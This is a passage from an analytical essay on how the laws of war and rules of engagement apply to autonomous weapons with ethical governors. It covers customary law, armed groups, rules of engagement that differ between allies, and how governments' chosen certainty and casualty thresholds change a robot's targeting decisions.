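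A state that leaves either ban is still forbidden to attack civilians or to attack indiscriminately, so the withdrawals are little evidence of whether Europe's governments still accept the principle of distinction. They do show that a robot programmed to lay no mines would be following a rule that its own government could abandon in peacetime with six months' notice.

### Customary law and the states that object

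A government can refuse to join a treaty and still accept much of what is in it. Azerbaijan has not joined Protocol I, but in a reply included in the United Nations report *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2024), it said that it had always taken the measures needed to carry out the customary rules that the Protocol codified.

It is hard to check whether states follow a custom because they believe the law requires it. An army may spare a village because its lawyers insist, because it is short of shells, or because the general has personal ties to the village.

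The ICRC spent nearly ten years looking for customary rules of war and published the result in 2005, in a study edited by Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck. Researchers collected treaties, military manuals, court judgments, official statements and reports of operations from nearly fifty countries. The study lists 161 rules and finds most of them binding in civil wars as well. Distinction is the first rule and proportionality the fourteenth. If the study is right, both rules bind India and the United States as much as they bind France.

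Two American government lawyers, John Bellinger of the State Department and William Haynes of the Defense Department, published a detailed reply in 2007. They thought the study relied too heavily on what governments write and too little on what their forces do. A government may use a military manual to tell its troops to avoid something as a matter of policy, without accepting that the law forbids it. They also wanted the study to give more weight to "specially affected" states, those with the most experience of the activity in question, and less to statements by the ICRC and private organisations.

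The objection to relying on military manuals is a good one, since a government can publish a manual with little effort. But conduct is also difficult to use as evidence, because an army that decides not to bomb a market usually leaves no public record of the decision. The argument for giving more weight to specially affected states is weaker. A country that often fights has more experience, but it also has more to gain from loose rules, and a country that is often bombed is surely specially affected too.

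Bellinger and Haynes illustrated their criticism with four rules, on relief workers, damage to the environment, exploding bullets and the power of courts to try foreigners for war crimes. They did not claim that every rule in the study was wrong, and their examples did not include distinction or proportionality, which the Pentagon's own manual treats as binding on American forces. The dispute is mostly about rules other than the ones that stopped the simulated aircraft at the hospital.

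A state that clearly objects to a custom while it is forming, and keeps objecting, may be exempt from it as a "persistent objector". According to the ICRC's study, the United States seems to be a persistent objector to the rule against causing widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. The study takes no position on whether a state can legally exempt itself from any of the laws of war this way. Many lawyers think no state can opt out of the most basic rules, such as the ban on torture. A government that started objecting to the protection of civilians today would be too late, because that custom has already formed.

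The Martens clause, another answer to gaps in the treaties, came out of a dispute at The Hague in 1899. Small countries such as Belgium feared that the draft rules gave occupying armies too much power over inhabitants who resisted. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed as a compromise that, in cases the treaty did not cover, people would remain protected by principles drawn from established usage, "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience. Later treaties, including Protocol I, repeat the clause.

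The Martens clause can be read cautiously, as only reminding states that custom continues to apply beside the treaty, or more boldly, as meaning that humanity and conscience can themselves make a weapon or an attack unlawful. States have never settled which reading is right. A programmer could do little with either, because the governor needs a condition that it can test. But lawyers can cite the clause against anyone who treats a list of prohibitions as permission for everything it omits.

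### Armed groups that cannot sign

Article 3, which all four Geneva Conventions share, sets minimum duties in a civil war for "each Party to the conflict", including militias. No party may murder, torture or take hostage people who are taking no active part in the fighting, including fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to continue.

Lawyers often explain why the laws of war bind rebels by saying that when a state ratifies a treaty, it binds everyone under its authority, including people who later rebel. Rebels may not accept this as consent, since they deny that the government can speak for them. Another explanation is that customary law binds any organised group able to fight a war. A third is that a group that governs territory, and wants others to treat it as a government, must take on a government's duties. This explanation suits a movement with courts and tax collectors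 better than a small band of fighters.

Some groups have asked to be bound by the laws of war. Protocol I lets a movement fighting a war of national liberation declare that it will apply the Conventions and the Protocol. The Polisario Front, which is fighting Morocco over Western Sahara, did so in 2015. Morocco had ratified the Protocol in 2011, so the rules then bound both sides equally. According to Wikipedia, this was the first such declaration to be accepted, because the states concerned in earlier attempts had not joined the Protocol.

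The Palestine Liberation Organization declared itself bound by the Conventions in 1982 and tried to join them by letter in 1989. Switzerland, which keeps the official list of parties, replied that it could not decide whether the letter counted, because states disagreed about whether a State of Palestine existed. That disagreement kept Palestine from joining until 2014, after the General Assembly had given it the status of an observer state.

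Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, avoids this difficulty by offering armed groups a written commitment of their own. More than fifty groups have promised in this way to give up anti-personnel mines. Others have not, and Human Rights Watch lists groups that recently used mines in Colombia, India, Myanmar, Pakistan, Sudan and several parts of West and Central Africa. A promise does not prove good conduct, whether an armed group or a state makes it.

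### Shared words that states read differently

A robot also has to follow a particular interpretation of its rules. Protocol I, for example, contains a presumption that protects people whose status is in doubt. Britain accepted this presumption in 1998, but explained that it applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect his own troops.

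In 2015, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained a presumption that people and objects are protected. Commanders were to act on the information they had, even in doubtful cases. The Pentagon rewrote the passage in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

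If an American commander saw a man carrying something long across a field at dusk, the 2015 text required the commander to look at the evidence but set no starting presumption. The 2023 text presumes that the man is protected unless the evidence shows otherwise. This considerable change brought the United States closer to a treaty it had refused to join, but a single government department made it and could in principle reverse it without asking any other state. Neither text, nor the Protocol, nor Britain's explanation gives a number for the governor's certainty threshold.

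States disagree more seriously about civilians who join the fighting. Under Protocol I, civilians lose their protection against attack "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Israel has not joined the Protocol, but its Supreme Court held in 2006 that this rule is customary law. The United States accepts the principle behind the rule but not its exact wording.

In 2009 the ICRC published guidance on what counts as direct participation in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm one side militarily, kill or injure protected people, or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, normally in one step, or be an essential part of a specific operation that does. It must also be meant to help one side at the expense of the other. A civilian who drives ammunition to gunners at the front participates directly, but one who drives it from a factory to a port does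 not. The truck is a lawful target in both cases, so the second driver may still die in an attack on it.

Critics of the guidance, particularly American military lawyers, object that a civilian who assembles roadside bombs in a workshop may count as participating only indirectly, even though soldiers would think him at least as dangerous as the person who buries the bombs. They also object that a man might fight at night and regain his protection from attack every morning. The guidance limits this problem: if a person's continuous role in an armed group is to fight, he can be targeted for as long as he holds that role. Critics would treat more of the group's members this way.

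Suppose two armies accept the same sentence about direct participation in hostilities, and each programs it into a robot. One robot classifies a bomb-maker walking home from his workshop as a civilian and moves on, but the other fires at him. Neither army has rejected the law, but the bomb-maker's neighbours cannot tell from the treaty whether a robot overhead would fire.

Such differences may be insincere. In May 2026 Edem Wosornu, a senior UN humanitarian official, told the Security Council that parties were choosing "increasingly permissive interpretations" of international law (United Nations, *Calls to Uphold International Law Dominate Security Council Debate on Civilian Protection*, 2026). Outsiders often find it hard to tell a sincere reading from a convenient one, and a programmer's own government will presumably say that its reading is sincere.

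### What people say about the rules

In 1999, for its *People on War* survey, the ICRC questioned nearly 13,000 people about the limits of war in twelve places that had lived through one, including Afghanistan, Bosnia, Colombia and Somalia. Of those surveyed, 64 per cent said that combatants must attack only other combatants and leave civilians alone. Another 29 per cent said that combatants should avoid civilians as much as possible, and only 3 per cent thought they could attack both combatants and civilians.

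The ICRC repeated the survey in 2016 with more than 17,000 people in sixteen countries. It asked about attacking enemy fighters in populated towns and villages, knowing that many civilians would die. In the countries at war, 78 per cent called such attacks wrong, compared with 50 per cent in Switzerland and the five permanent members of the Security Council. So people in the states that had done most to write the law were more willing to accept this kind of harm than people who might suffer it. Some of those who accepted it may have had proportionality in mind, since the law does not forbid every attack in which civilians will die.

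Opinion about torture was less steady. In 1999, 66 per cent said that a captured enemy fighter could not be tortured for important military information, but in 2016 only 48 per cent did. The two surveys covered different sets of countries, which may explain some of the fall. In 2019 the polling company Ipsos questioned about 16,000 people aged 20 to 35 for the ICRC, and 41 per cent thought such torture acceptable. The ban on torture is one of the most firmly established rules in international law, so a rule can have much stronger acceptance in law than among the public.

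People may also approve of a rule in a survey but abandon it when they would lose something by following it. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this with Americans in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Their subjects read an invented news story about a war with Iran, in which the United States could choose between a march on Tehran that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike on the city of Mashhad that would kill 100,000 civilians in the hope of shocking Iran into surrender. About 56 per cent preferred the strike, and about 48 per cent still did when the story put civilian deaths at two million. In another version, a conventional bombing raid would kill 100,000 people, and 67 per cent approved.

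In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the experiment with changes. Support for the bombing was lower when people had first considered whether it was legal and ethical, and a strong majority of Americans said that targeting civilians was wrong. The two results are compatible because many people accept the rule but would break it to save their own soldiers, especially if nobody reminds them of it.

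Both experiments described imaginary wars to people at home, and neither shows what Iranians would have chosen. The subjects who chose the strike were told it would save the lives of 20,000 compatriots. If robots did the ground fighting, part of that reason would disappear, and public support for sparing the enemy's civilians might be firmer than these figures indicate. As far as I can tell from the published experiments, this remains a guess.

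### Violations, denials and excuses

The rule protecting hospitals has the widest formal acceptance of any rule in the governor, with 196 ratifications, but armies often break it. Wosornu told the Security Council that the UN recorded more than 1,350 attacks on medical care in 18 conflicts in 2025. The ICRC's *The operational and humanitarian consequences of disregard for the rules of war*, from June 2026, describes respect for the law as "under unprecedented strain". Given this record, it is fair to question how much the ratifications mean.

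A state can break a rule and still accept it. In 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to exceptions within the rule confirms the rule. For example, a government that bombs a hospital and then claims that the enemy was firing from the roof concedes that it needed such a reason. Keitel made no such concession when he dismissed Canaris's protest.

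But excuses can also weaken a rule. In February 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross complained in *Respect for IHL supports fundamental human rights in the most extreme circumstances* that parties were invoking exceptions to defend repeated attacks on medical staff, health facilities and civilian infrastructure. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told a meeting in Geneva that November that the rules were "too often ignored, rejected or used to justify violations", according to Arab News' *Red Cross chief urges international law respect amid rampant abuses*. If an army calls every hospital it hits a command post and never produces evidence, it accepts little more than the wording of the rule that protects hospitals.

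A government's acceptance of a rule shows more clearly in what it does when the rule is inconvenient. In 2022 an Austrian court convicted an Austrian of war crimes he had committed as a volunteer with the Ukrainian forces in 2015, and a higher court then increased his sentence to three years, two of them on probation. Austria gained no military advantage from the prosecution. Another sign of acceptance is letting outsiders investigate. Protocol I provides for an international fact-finding commission, but by June 2024 only 76 of the protocol's 174 parties had agreed in advance to let the commission investigate complaints against them. Russia withdrew its agreement in 2019.

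Governments are still willing to declare their support for the laws of war. In 2024, Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa launched an initiative with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to strengthen commitment to the existing law. It had 89 member states a year later, according to Global IHL Initiative's *World leaders united in defence of international humanitarian law* (2025), and 127 by November 2026. More than 160 states helped work out practical steps, which ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) presents as a way to turn renewed commitment into action. Joining requires little of a government, so the numbers are better evidence that it would be embarrassed to reject the law openly than that its army will obey it.

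### What a robot could carry as common ground

The laws of war most likely to be accepted by all sides are the prohibitions on attacking people who have surrendered, people too badly wounded to fight, medical staff and hospitals. Every state has joined treaties that contain these prohibitions, and customary law extends them to armed groups. The prohibition on targeting civilians is also widely accepted. Fewer states have joined the treaty that contains it, but the others still accept the rule, and no government claims a general right to break it. An enemy commander who found these rules in a captured robot would recognise them as rules his own side accepts, even if his troops had been breaking them.

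Under the Conventions, a hospital can lose its protection if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, but normally only after a warning has gone unheeded. Both sides accept this exception, but it needs care because the attacker decides whether it applies. A programmer could leave the exception out, which would make the robot stricter than the law.

States share only the wording of the rules on proportionality, doubt about a person's status, and direct participation in hostilities. The scale, threshold or definition that software needs to apply each rule comes from one government. The bans on mines and cluster munitions bind the states that joined them, and are not common ground between, say, Poland and Lebanon, and even less so between Ukraine and Russia.

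When readings of a prohibition differ, a programmer could choose the strictest. A robot that held its fire whenever there was any real doubt would satisfy the Protocol, the British explanation and both versions of the American manual. The robot's government might still object, since Britain added the words about protecting its troops to avoid being held to the strictest reading.

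## Whom rules of engagement bind

The enemy commander who recognised the hospital rule in a captured robot would not be bound by its rules of engagement. A headquarters writes those for its own forces, usually in secret, and can change them overnight. They can still determine whether he lives or dies, and whether people who are not fighting do.

### Orders within one chain of command

Rules of engagement bind soldiers because their own country's law punishes them for disobeying lawful orders. In the United States, the defence secretary approves standing rules, last revised in 2005, and commanders below him adapt them to a region, a mission and a unit. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* compares the result to a Russian doll, because each commander's rules must fit inside those of the commander above. There can be up to nine levels below the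 standing rules, with a pocket-sized card for soldiers at the bottom.

Commanders may tighten the rules they receive but may not exceed them. According to the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), they must notify the defence secretary if they further restrict rules he has approved. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a guide that any country can use, notes that some armies treat these rules as commands and others only as guidance.

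A set of rules of engagement may bind only the guards of a single building. After a bomb destroyed the American embassy in Beirut in April 1983, the marines guarding the temporary embassy received new rules on a blue card. Marines elsewhere in the city kept the old white card, as Phillips recounts. That October a truck bomb killed 241 marines and sailors at their barracks by the airport. Martins (1994), in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, says that the sentries had contradictory rules and reacted tentatively as the truck approached.

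Soldiers who misuse the rules answer to their own army. In Somalia in 1993, an American soldier killed an unarmed civilian who was running away, and later said that he had fired a warning shot, as the rules allowed. According to Martins, a court martial convicted him of negligent homicide but also complained that nobody had stated the rules clearly to the soldiers. The civilian had even less chance of knowing the rules, or of knowing that American soldiers might find him suspicious because he ran.

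### Law, policy and tactics in one rule

Martins mentions a rule that required the crew of an American F-111 to confirm that all its targeting equipment worked before they bombed a Libyan barracks next to a populated area. The rule helped the crew meet their legal duty to take precautions. It also made political sense, since pictures of dead families would have turned opinion against the raid, and military sense, since a bomb aimed with faulty equipment would probably miss.

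The families beside the barracks might not care which of these reasons lay behind the rule until one of the reasons no longer applied. If the US government stopped worrying about its image, it could drop any part of the rule that went beyond the law, but it would still have a duty to take feasible precautions. Arkin's ethical governor recorded only one origin for each rule. The F-111 rule has two, so an operator who saw only the label "rules of engagement" might think he could delete the whole rule.

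Commanders sometimes repeat the law in their rules of engagement. The *Operational Law Handbook* gives the example of rules that reinforce the ban on destroying religious property. Removing such a rule from the soldiers' card doesn't change their legal duty, although some of them may think it does.

Cole and colleagues also raise a difficulty for Arkin's obligations to fire. They draft rules of engagement as prohibitions, restrictions and permissions, and say that armies should assign missions in separate operations orders. On this account, the rule to engage enemy convoys in Arkin's simulation was a mission order, though it is still open to the complaint that one side wrote it. But a robot given only the laws of war and rules of engagement drafted this way might have no reason to attack anything except in self-defence, since the American standing rules oblige commanders to defend their units.

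Rules of engagement are supposed to stay within the law, but the law's limits can be unclear. In counter-insurgency campaigns, these rules have often let soldiers attack unmarked civilian vehicles, even some that appeared to be giving the wounded life-saving care. The First Geneva Convention makes the red cross and red crescent the signs of protected medical vehicles, and an ordinary pickup truck has neither. One military reason for such rules is that insurgents have used unmarked vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence after a fight.

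The legal case is weaker than it looks. The red cross emblem marks who is protected, but the law protects a man too badly wounded to fight whether or not he is under one. The same Convention also says that no one may be molested for having nursed the wounded. A driver who collects his bleeding cousin is not taking a direct part in hostilities, though one who collects rifles for the next ambush may well be. A robot whose only rule on the subject forbids attacks on vehicles with the emblem has no rule that protects either driver. Its programmers would have followed the wording about emblems but missed the purpose, which is to help the wounded.

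### Why the enemy owes these rules nothing

The American order to hold fire at a cemetery in 2006 gave the Taliban no duties, not even to spare American funerals, though the laws of war protected any civilians who attended one. No state can impose a duty on another just by announcing it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, confirmed in its 2006 principles on unilateral declarations that such a declaration binds another state only as far as that state has clearly accepted it.

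Rules of engagement affect what happens to the enemy. American soldiers may respond with force to "hostile intent", which the *Operational Law Handbook* defines as a threat of imminent force, including force meant to impede their mission. "Imminent", it adds, does not necessarily mean immediate. Soldiers judge the threat by the facts they know at the time, so the American rules may lead them to kill a man who is reaching into his coat for his papers, even though those rules place no duty on him.

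The American authorities can also declare a whole group hostile. Soldiers may then attack its members because they belong to it, without waiting for a threatening act, unless those members have surrendered or are too sick or wounded to fight. The American definition covers civilian groups as well as armies, but a declaration cannot remove the legal protection of civilians who take no part in the fighting. In a robot, the declaration might be one new entry in a list of targets.

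### When a one-sided promise binds its maker

A state can bind itself through public statements. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the Nuclear Tests cases were pending, the French president and his ministers said publicly that France's 1974 atmospheric tests would be its last. In December 1974 the Court held that these statements legally bound France.

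A declaration has this effect if the state makes it publicly and intends to be bound. No other state has to accept it or give anything in return. The declaring state cannot then reconsider it at will. However, the Court cautioned that a statement limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted restrictively.

Secret rules of engagement fail the requirement of publicity. They would normally fail the requirement of intent too, because a headquarters instructing its own troops is not promising the enemy anything. A leak would make the rules public, but it would not mean that the headquarters had intended to make a promise.

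Deliberate publication may not be enough either. During the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, France made public the rules for its warships in the Persian Gulf. Phillips reports that they would fire on forces that refused to stop attacking a neutral merchant ship when a French vessel was answering its distress call. A tanker captain might have chosen his route with this in mind. But the announcement was mainly a warning to attackers, and it is hard to read it as a promise to the captain that France would never change the rule.

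A government could publicly declare that its robots will never attack a funeral and that it considers itself legally bound. The American officials declined to promise that they would always avoid cemeteries. That promise would have bound the United States but not the Taliban.

A public restraint may still give the enemy a moral reason to restrain himself. If he knows that his opponent has given up a kind of attack, he can do the same, and a practice may develop that both sides rely on. If the rule is secret, he knows only that no missile came, and he can't tell whether his opponent held back or cloud prevented the attack.

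### The Taliban's code of conduct

The Taliban also had unilateral rules. Their leadership issued the Layha, a code of conduct for its fighters, in 2006 and revised it in 2009 and 2010. Under the 2010 edition, fighters had to try hard to avoid harming ordinary people and save suicide attacks for important targets. The edition also moved the decision to execute captured soldiers from ordinary fighters to senior figures, much as an army lets only senior commanders authorize the use of certain weapons.

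Other parts of the Layha were brutal. It directed judges to sentence contractors to death if they carried fuel and supplies for foreign forces. An Afghan truck driver could therefore face execution under a code he had never accepted, even if he could find no other work. The code's gentler rules did not reliably protect people. In 2010 the UN mission in Afghanistan attributed about three-quarters of civilian deaths to the Taliban and other groups fighting the government.

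If an American robot acts ethically because it obeys its commanders' rules of engagement, a Taliban robot that obeyed the Layha, the Taliban's code, would seem to act ethically for the same reason. An obvious and good reply is that American rules must stay within the laws of war, while parts of the Layha do not. But that reply makes the laws of war, rather than the rules of engagement, mainly responsible for the American robot's ethical conduct. The Taliban would answer that their code rests on Islamic law, which they too regard as more than the will of one commander. Each side can therefore place its own orders inside a larger body of rules, and they would then disagree about which larger body has authority over the truck driver.

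### Third parties at sea and in the air

Treaties have a similar limit. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for an outside state without its consent. The state must accept a duty expressly and in writing, but it is presumed to accept a right that the parties meant to give it unless there is a sign to the contrary. A treaty's rule can also bind outside states if it becomes customary law, as the rule of distinction has.

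Wedgwood, in *Propositions on the Law of War after the Kosovo Campaign*, complained that treaty negotiators were abandoning state consent, partly by claiming jurisdiction over third parties. The best-known example is the International Criminal Court. The United States has not joined it, but the Court may try an American for a war crime committed in a country that has. This is less of an exception to state consent than it seems, since travellers are subject to the law of the country they are in. It is more disputed whether that country may transfer its power to try them to an international court.

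The high seas belong to no country, so a state at war cannot simply close part of them to everyone else. Customary law does let it impose a blockade, and if the blockade is declared, effective and impartial, neutral ships must respect it even though they have not agreed to it. The state has no comparable power to impose an exclusion zone. The San Remo Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare that experts completed in 1994, accepts such zones only in exceptional cases. The state must announce the zone, keep it no larger than it needs, and apply the same law inside as outside. A neutral fishing boat that strays into one is in greater danger but is still a civilian object.

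During the Falklands War, Britain announced a zone 200 nautical miles in radius and said it would treat any unauthorised ship or aircraft inside as hostile. It reserved the right to take further measures in self-defence and did not promise that Argentine ships outside the zone would be safe, though some people understood it that way. On 2 May 1982 the British war cabinet changed the rules of engagement to allow an attack on Argentine warships outside the zone. A British submarine then sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, and 323 of her crew died. As an enemy warship, she had been a lawful target inside or outside the zone, so the change removed only the protection that a British order had given her crew.

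The passengers of Iran Air flight 655 were in a different position. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing along a recognised civil air route, and the cruiser was inside Iranian territorial waters.

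The United States had published a notice in 1987 warning pilots that they might be at risk if they failed to answer American warships and behaved threateningly. The cruiser's rules of engagement let its captain fire in response to hostile intent, before any attack. Most of the ship's radio warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Others went out on the civil emergency frequency, but they addressed an unidentified aircraft instead of using the flight's number. The airliner did not reply, which seemed to the cruiser's crew to confirm that it was hostile.

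Neither the notice nor the rules could legally oblige an Iranian airline pilot, let alone a child on board, to satisfy an American captain. The captain could reasonably treat an answer as evidence that an aircraft was friendly. But silence is poor evidence of an attack when the pilot may not have heard the question or known that it was meant for him. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

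American commanders had reason to be nervous, because in 1987 Iraqi missiles had hit another American warship, the *Stark*, which had not fired in self-defence, and killed 37 sailors. Phillips describes the commanders' problem as finding a middle ground between the *Stark* and the *Vincennes*. The navy writes the rule, and its own sailors are at risk if a ship waits too long to fire. The airliner's passengers, who are at risk if the ship fires too soon, have no part in setting the balance.

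Autonomous ships would make such rules more important. According to Defense One (2023), the 1990s manual on the law of naval warfare was written without them in mind, and experts from six countries, including India, Japan and the United States, have since written the Newport Manual to fill the gap. A programmer could easily turn "inside the zone" and "no answer" into conditions for an attack. If an airliner's crew could not hear the robot either, repeated calls would make no difference.

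### Allies with different rules

Allies fighting the same enemy may have different rules of engagement. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Canadian pilots joined American air patrols over the Persian Gulf. The Canadian government decided how to use them in the region, while American commanders directed their flights. Phillips writes that the pilots' immediate concern was knowing when they could fire to protect themselves or others without starting the war. The coalition air forces later reconciled their national rules by negotiation.

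Governments also attach national caveats, which limit what a foreign commander may ask of their troops. In Afghanistan, Germany kept its ground forces mostly in the north, although NATO's heaviest fighting was often in the south. Soldiers from different allied countries might therefore follow different rules when dealing with the same Afghan villager.

Even the right of self-defence differs between allies. Cole and colleagues note that some countries treat defending one's unit as a right, others treat it as both a right and an obligation, and some let commanders restrict it. Under the American rules, self-defence includes defending nearby American forces, but only the president or the defence secretary may authorise troops to defend designated foreign forces. A robot that allies shared and that followed these rules could protect an American platoon under fire, but might need that authorisation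 to protect a Dutch platoon beside it.

The robot's programmers would also have to decide what it should do when no rule covers a situation. In the Sanremo handbook, Cole and colleagues assume that, except in self-defence, commanders have no authority to take an action the rules do not address. According to the *Operational Law Handbook*, American commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic unless someone has restricted it. If nobody had written a rule about a new kind of munition, an American robot could treat it as available, but a robot following the Sanremo handbook could not.

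Loading every ally's prohibitions would avoid the problem, since the robot would be as strict as the strictest ally on each point. But a robot that could not fire in the south because of one government and could not use a certain bomb because of another might soon be of little use. Cole and colleagues advise allies to negotiate instead of settling for the lowest common denominator. They also recommend a table of each partner's rules, which programmers could adapt so that the robot followed the rules of whichever country commanded it that day. The farmer below would then face new rules at each change of command, with no sign that they had changed.

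Machines that follow the same rule may behave differently because they differ in what they can detect. In the Gulf War, a pilot needed two independent electronic identifications before attacking an aircraft. Phillips reports that the F-15 and the F/A-18 carried the necessary equipment but the F-14 did not. The rule could therefore let an F-15 pilot fire while an F-14 pilot looking at the same aircraft had to wait for help.

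### When governments change the rules

American policy on civilian harm has changed quickly with changes of government. By December 2023 the whole Defense Department had orders to reduce civilian harm, according to Myers (2023) in *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*. On 30 September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the country's generals and admirals that there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". At a briefing on the war with Iran on 2 March 2026, he again promised "no stupid rules of engagement" (The New Republic, *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating*) and complained of allies who hesitated to use force.

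Human Rights Watch replied in *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) that rules of engagement must always accord with the laws of war. It also accused Hegseth of weakening the posts and procedures meant to ensure that American forces obey those laws. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation to a September 2026 meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, although it had helped to found the group that met.

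Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* makes a respectable version of Hegseth's complaint. It argues that rules based on minimum force suit peacekeeping, but that in a major war they restrict forces more than the law requires and may cause the mission to fail. *Not Business as Usual*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes debate over rules of engagement as common across American administrations and part of healthy discussion. A government can remove restrictions that go beyond the law without breaking it. But a listener cannot tell whether Hegseth's "no stupid rules" refers to these extra restrictions or to the legal ones.

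The speeches also don't show which rules have changed, since most of the standing rules are secret. The strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, two days before the March briefing, killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon later announced an investigation. There isn't enough evidence to blame looser rules. The New Republic asked whether planners had relied on old information, because images from 2013 showed the school as part of a naval base and images from 2016 showed a wall between the two. If so, even a strict rule against attacking schools might not have stopped the strike.

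Guidance that Hegseth signed in December 2025 lets commanders in the United States act against drones beyond their base fences and counts unauthorised surveillance of designated sites as a threat, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Allows Drone Defense Beyond US Base Perimeters* (2026). A flight past a base that did not count as a threat before could therefore count as one under the new definition, whatever its pilot intended.

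In April 2026 the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine but did not release the text. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, a new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

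Defenders of rules of engagement can reply that a strict rule protects people without binding them, but whoever issues the rule can withdraw that protection. In 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis dropped a requirement that had kept American aircraft from attacking many Taliban fighters unless they were near friendly forces. Fighters far from those forces lost that protection even if they had done nothing new.

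A change in the rules takes time to have its full effect on human soldiers. Martins argues that once shooting starts, soldiers act on principles that training and experience have fixed in their minds, so a new rules card may do little until they have practised with it. A robot has no such habits, so an update can change its behaviour overnight. Villagers who have learned over months that aircraft leave funerals alone will go on gathering at the cemetery after an update has removed that rule.

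## What follows when one side's moral preferences are built into weapons

A headquarters can keep the ban on attacks near cultural landmarks but still endanger the people at the cemetery by changing what the software counts as a landmark. The rule would still be labeled "Laws of war", and a lawyer who checked the list would find every rule in place.

### Choices made under the label "law"

In Arkin's simulation, the description of the rule that stopped the attack on the funeral mentioned buildings dedicated to religion, art and science, but a cemetery is not a building. The Hague Convention of 1954, the main treaty on cultural property in war, covers property "of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people", which fits a royal tomb better than a village graveyard. It forbids hostile acts against the property itself, but not against soldiers standing beside it. Arkin and colleagues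 counted the cemetery as a landmark and extended the protection to targets nearby. Both decisions favoured the mourners, but the treaty's wording required neither.

Another programmer could read the same treaty and leave village cemeteries off the map, or protect soldiers only within ten metres of a grave. The governor would then have moved on to its later checks and might have approved the attack. It would still have counted harm to civilian mourners as collateral damage, but would have allowed that harm up to the limit in the table.

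The certainty threshold involves a similar choice, and a little arithmetic brings it out. Suppose an army thinks that killing a civilian by mistake is k times as bad as letting a fighter go by mistake. If the software gives a probability p that a man is a fighter, firing at him has an expected cost of k(1 − p) and holding fire has an expected cost of p. Firing is the less costly option only if

p > k / (k + 1).

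A threshold of 95 per cent corresponds to a k of 19, and a threshold of 99 per cent to a k of 99. The thresholds differ by only four percentage points, but the second army gives about five times as much weight to the civilian's life. The law does not require anyone to weigh lives this way, and many people would refuse to. Still, an officer who sets the threshold at 95 per cent has acted as if he had chosen a weight of 19, which the law of distinction does not specify.

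The threshold's effect also depends on who counts as a fighter. A program learns to recognise fighters from examples that people have labelled, so it learns the labellers' definition. In 2012 the New York Times reported, citing several officials, that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless evidence after their deaths cleared them. The administration later denied that it automatically counted such men as combatants. If engineers trained a robot on records labelled as the newspaper described, it might classify a shepherd as a "combatant" with 99 per cent certainty. Testing might not reveal the problem, because testers who used the same records would score the answer as correct.

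### Two robots and one convoy

In this invented example, two countries, Arden and Brenna, have joined the same treaty, which contains the rules on distinction, doubt and proportionality, and have bought the same model of robot. Arden allows the robot to attack a supply convoy if its software calculates at least a 95 per cent probability that the convoy is military and predicts no more than five bystander deaths. Brenna sets these limits at 98 per cent and two deaths.

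Four trucks carrying eight people drive past a crowded bus stop. Both robots calculate a 96 per cent chance that the trucks are military and estimate that an attack would kill three people at the stop. Arden's robot attacks, and Brenna's holds its fire. The table shows what would happen if the readings were different.

| Certainty that the convoy is military | Expected bystander deaths | Arden's robot | Brenna's robot |
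|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 3 | Attacks | Holds fire: too uncertain, too many deaths |
| 99% | 3 | Attacks | Holds fire: too many deaths |
| 96% | 1 | Attacks | Holds fire: too uncertain |
| 99% | 1 | Attacks | Attacks |

Both governments can say that their robots obey the treaty. A court might condemn a limit of five hundred deaths for one truckload of shells, but it would have difficulty choosing between a limit of two and a limit of five.

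Suppose a hundred convoys like the first one pass. If the software's estimates are accurate, Arden's robots destroy 96 military convoys and four civilian ones, killing about 300 bystanders and 32 people in the civilian trucks. Brenna's robots kill nobody but let 96 loads of military supplies reach the front. If the loads are shells for guns that are firing on a Brennan town, people in that town may die because of Brenna's restraint. Unlike the people at the bus stop, the townspeople can at least complain to the government that chose the numbers.

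It may not even be possible to say which army is stricter. A third country, Corva, might require 99 per cent certainty but accept ten deaths. Civilian truck drivers would be safer with Corva's robots than with Arden's, but people at bus stops would be in more danger. Ranking the two countries would mean deciding how much the drivers' safety matters compared with the bystanders'.

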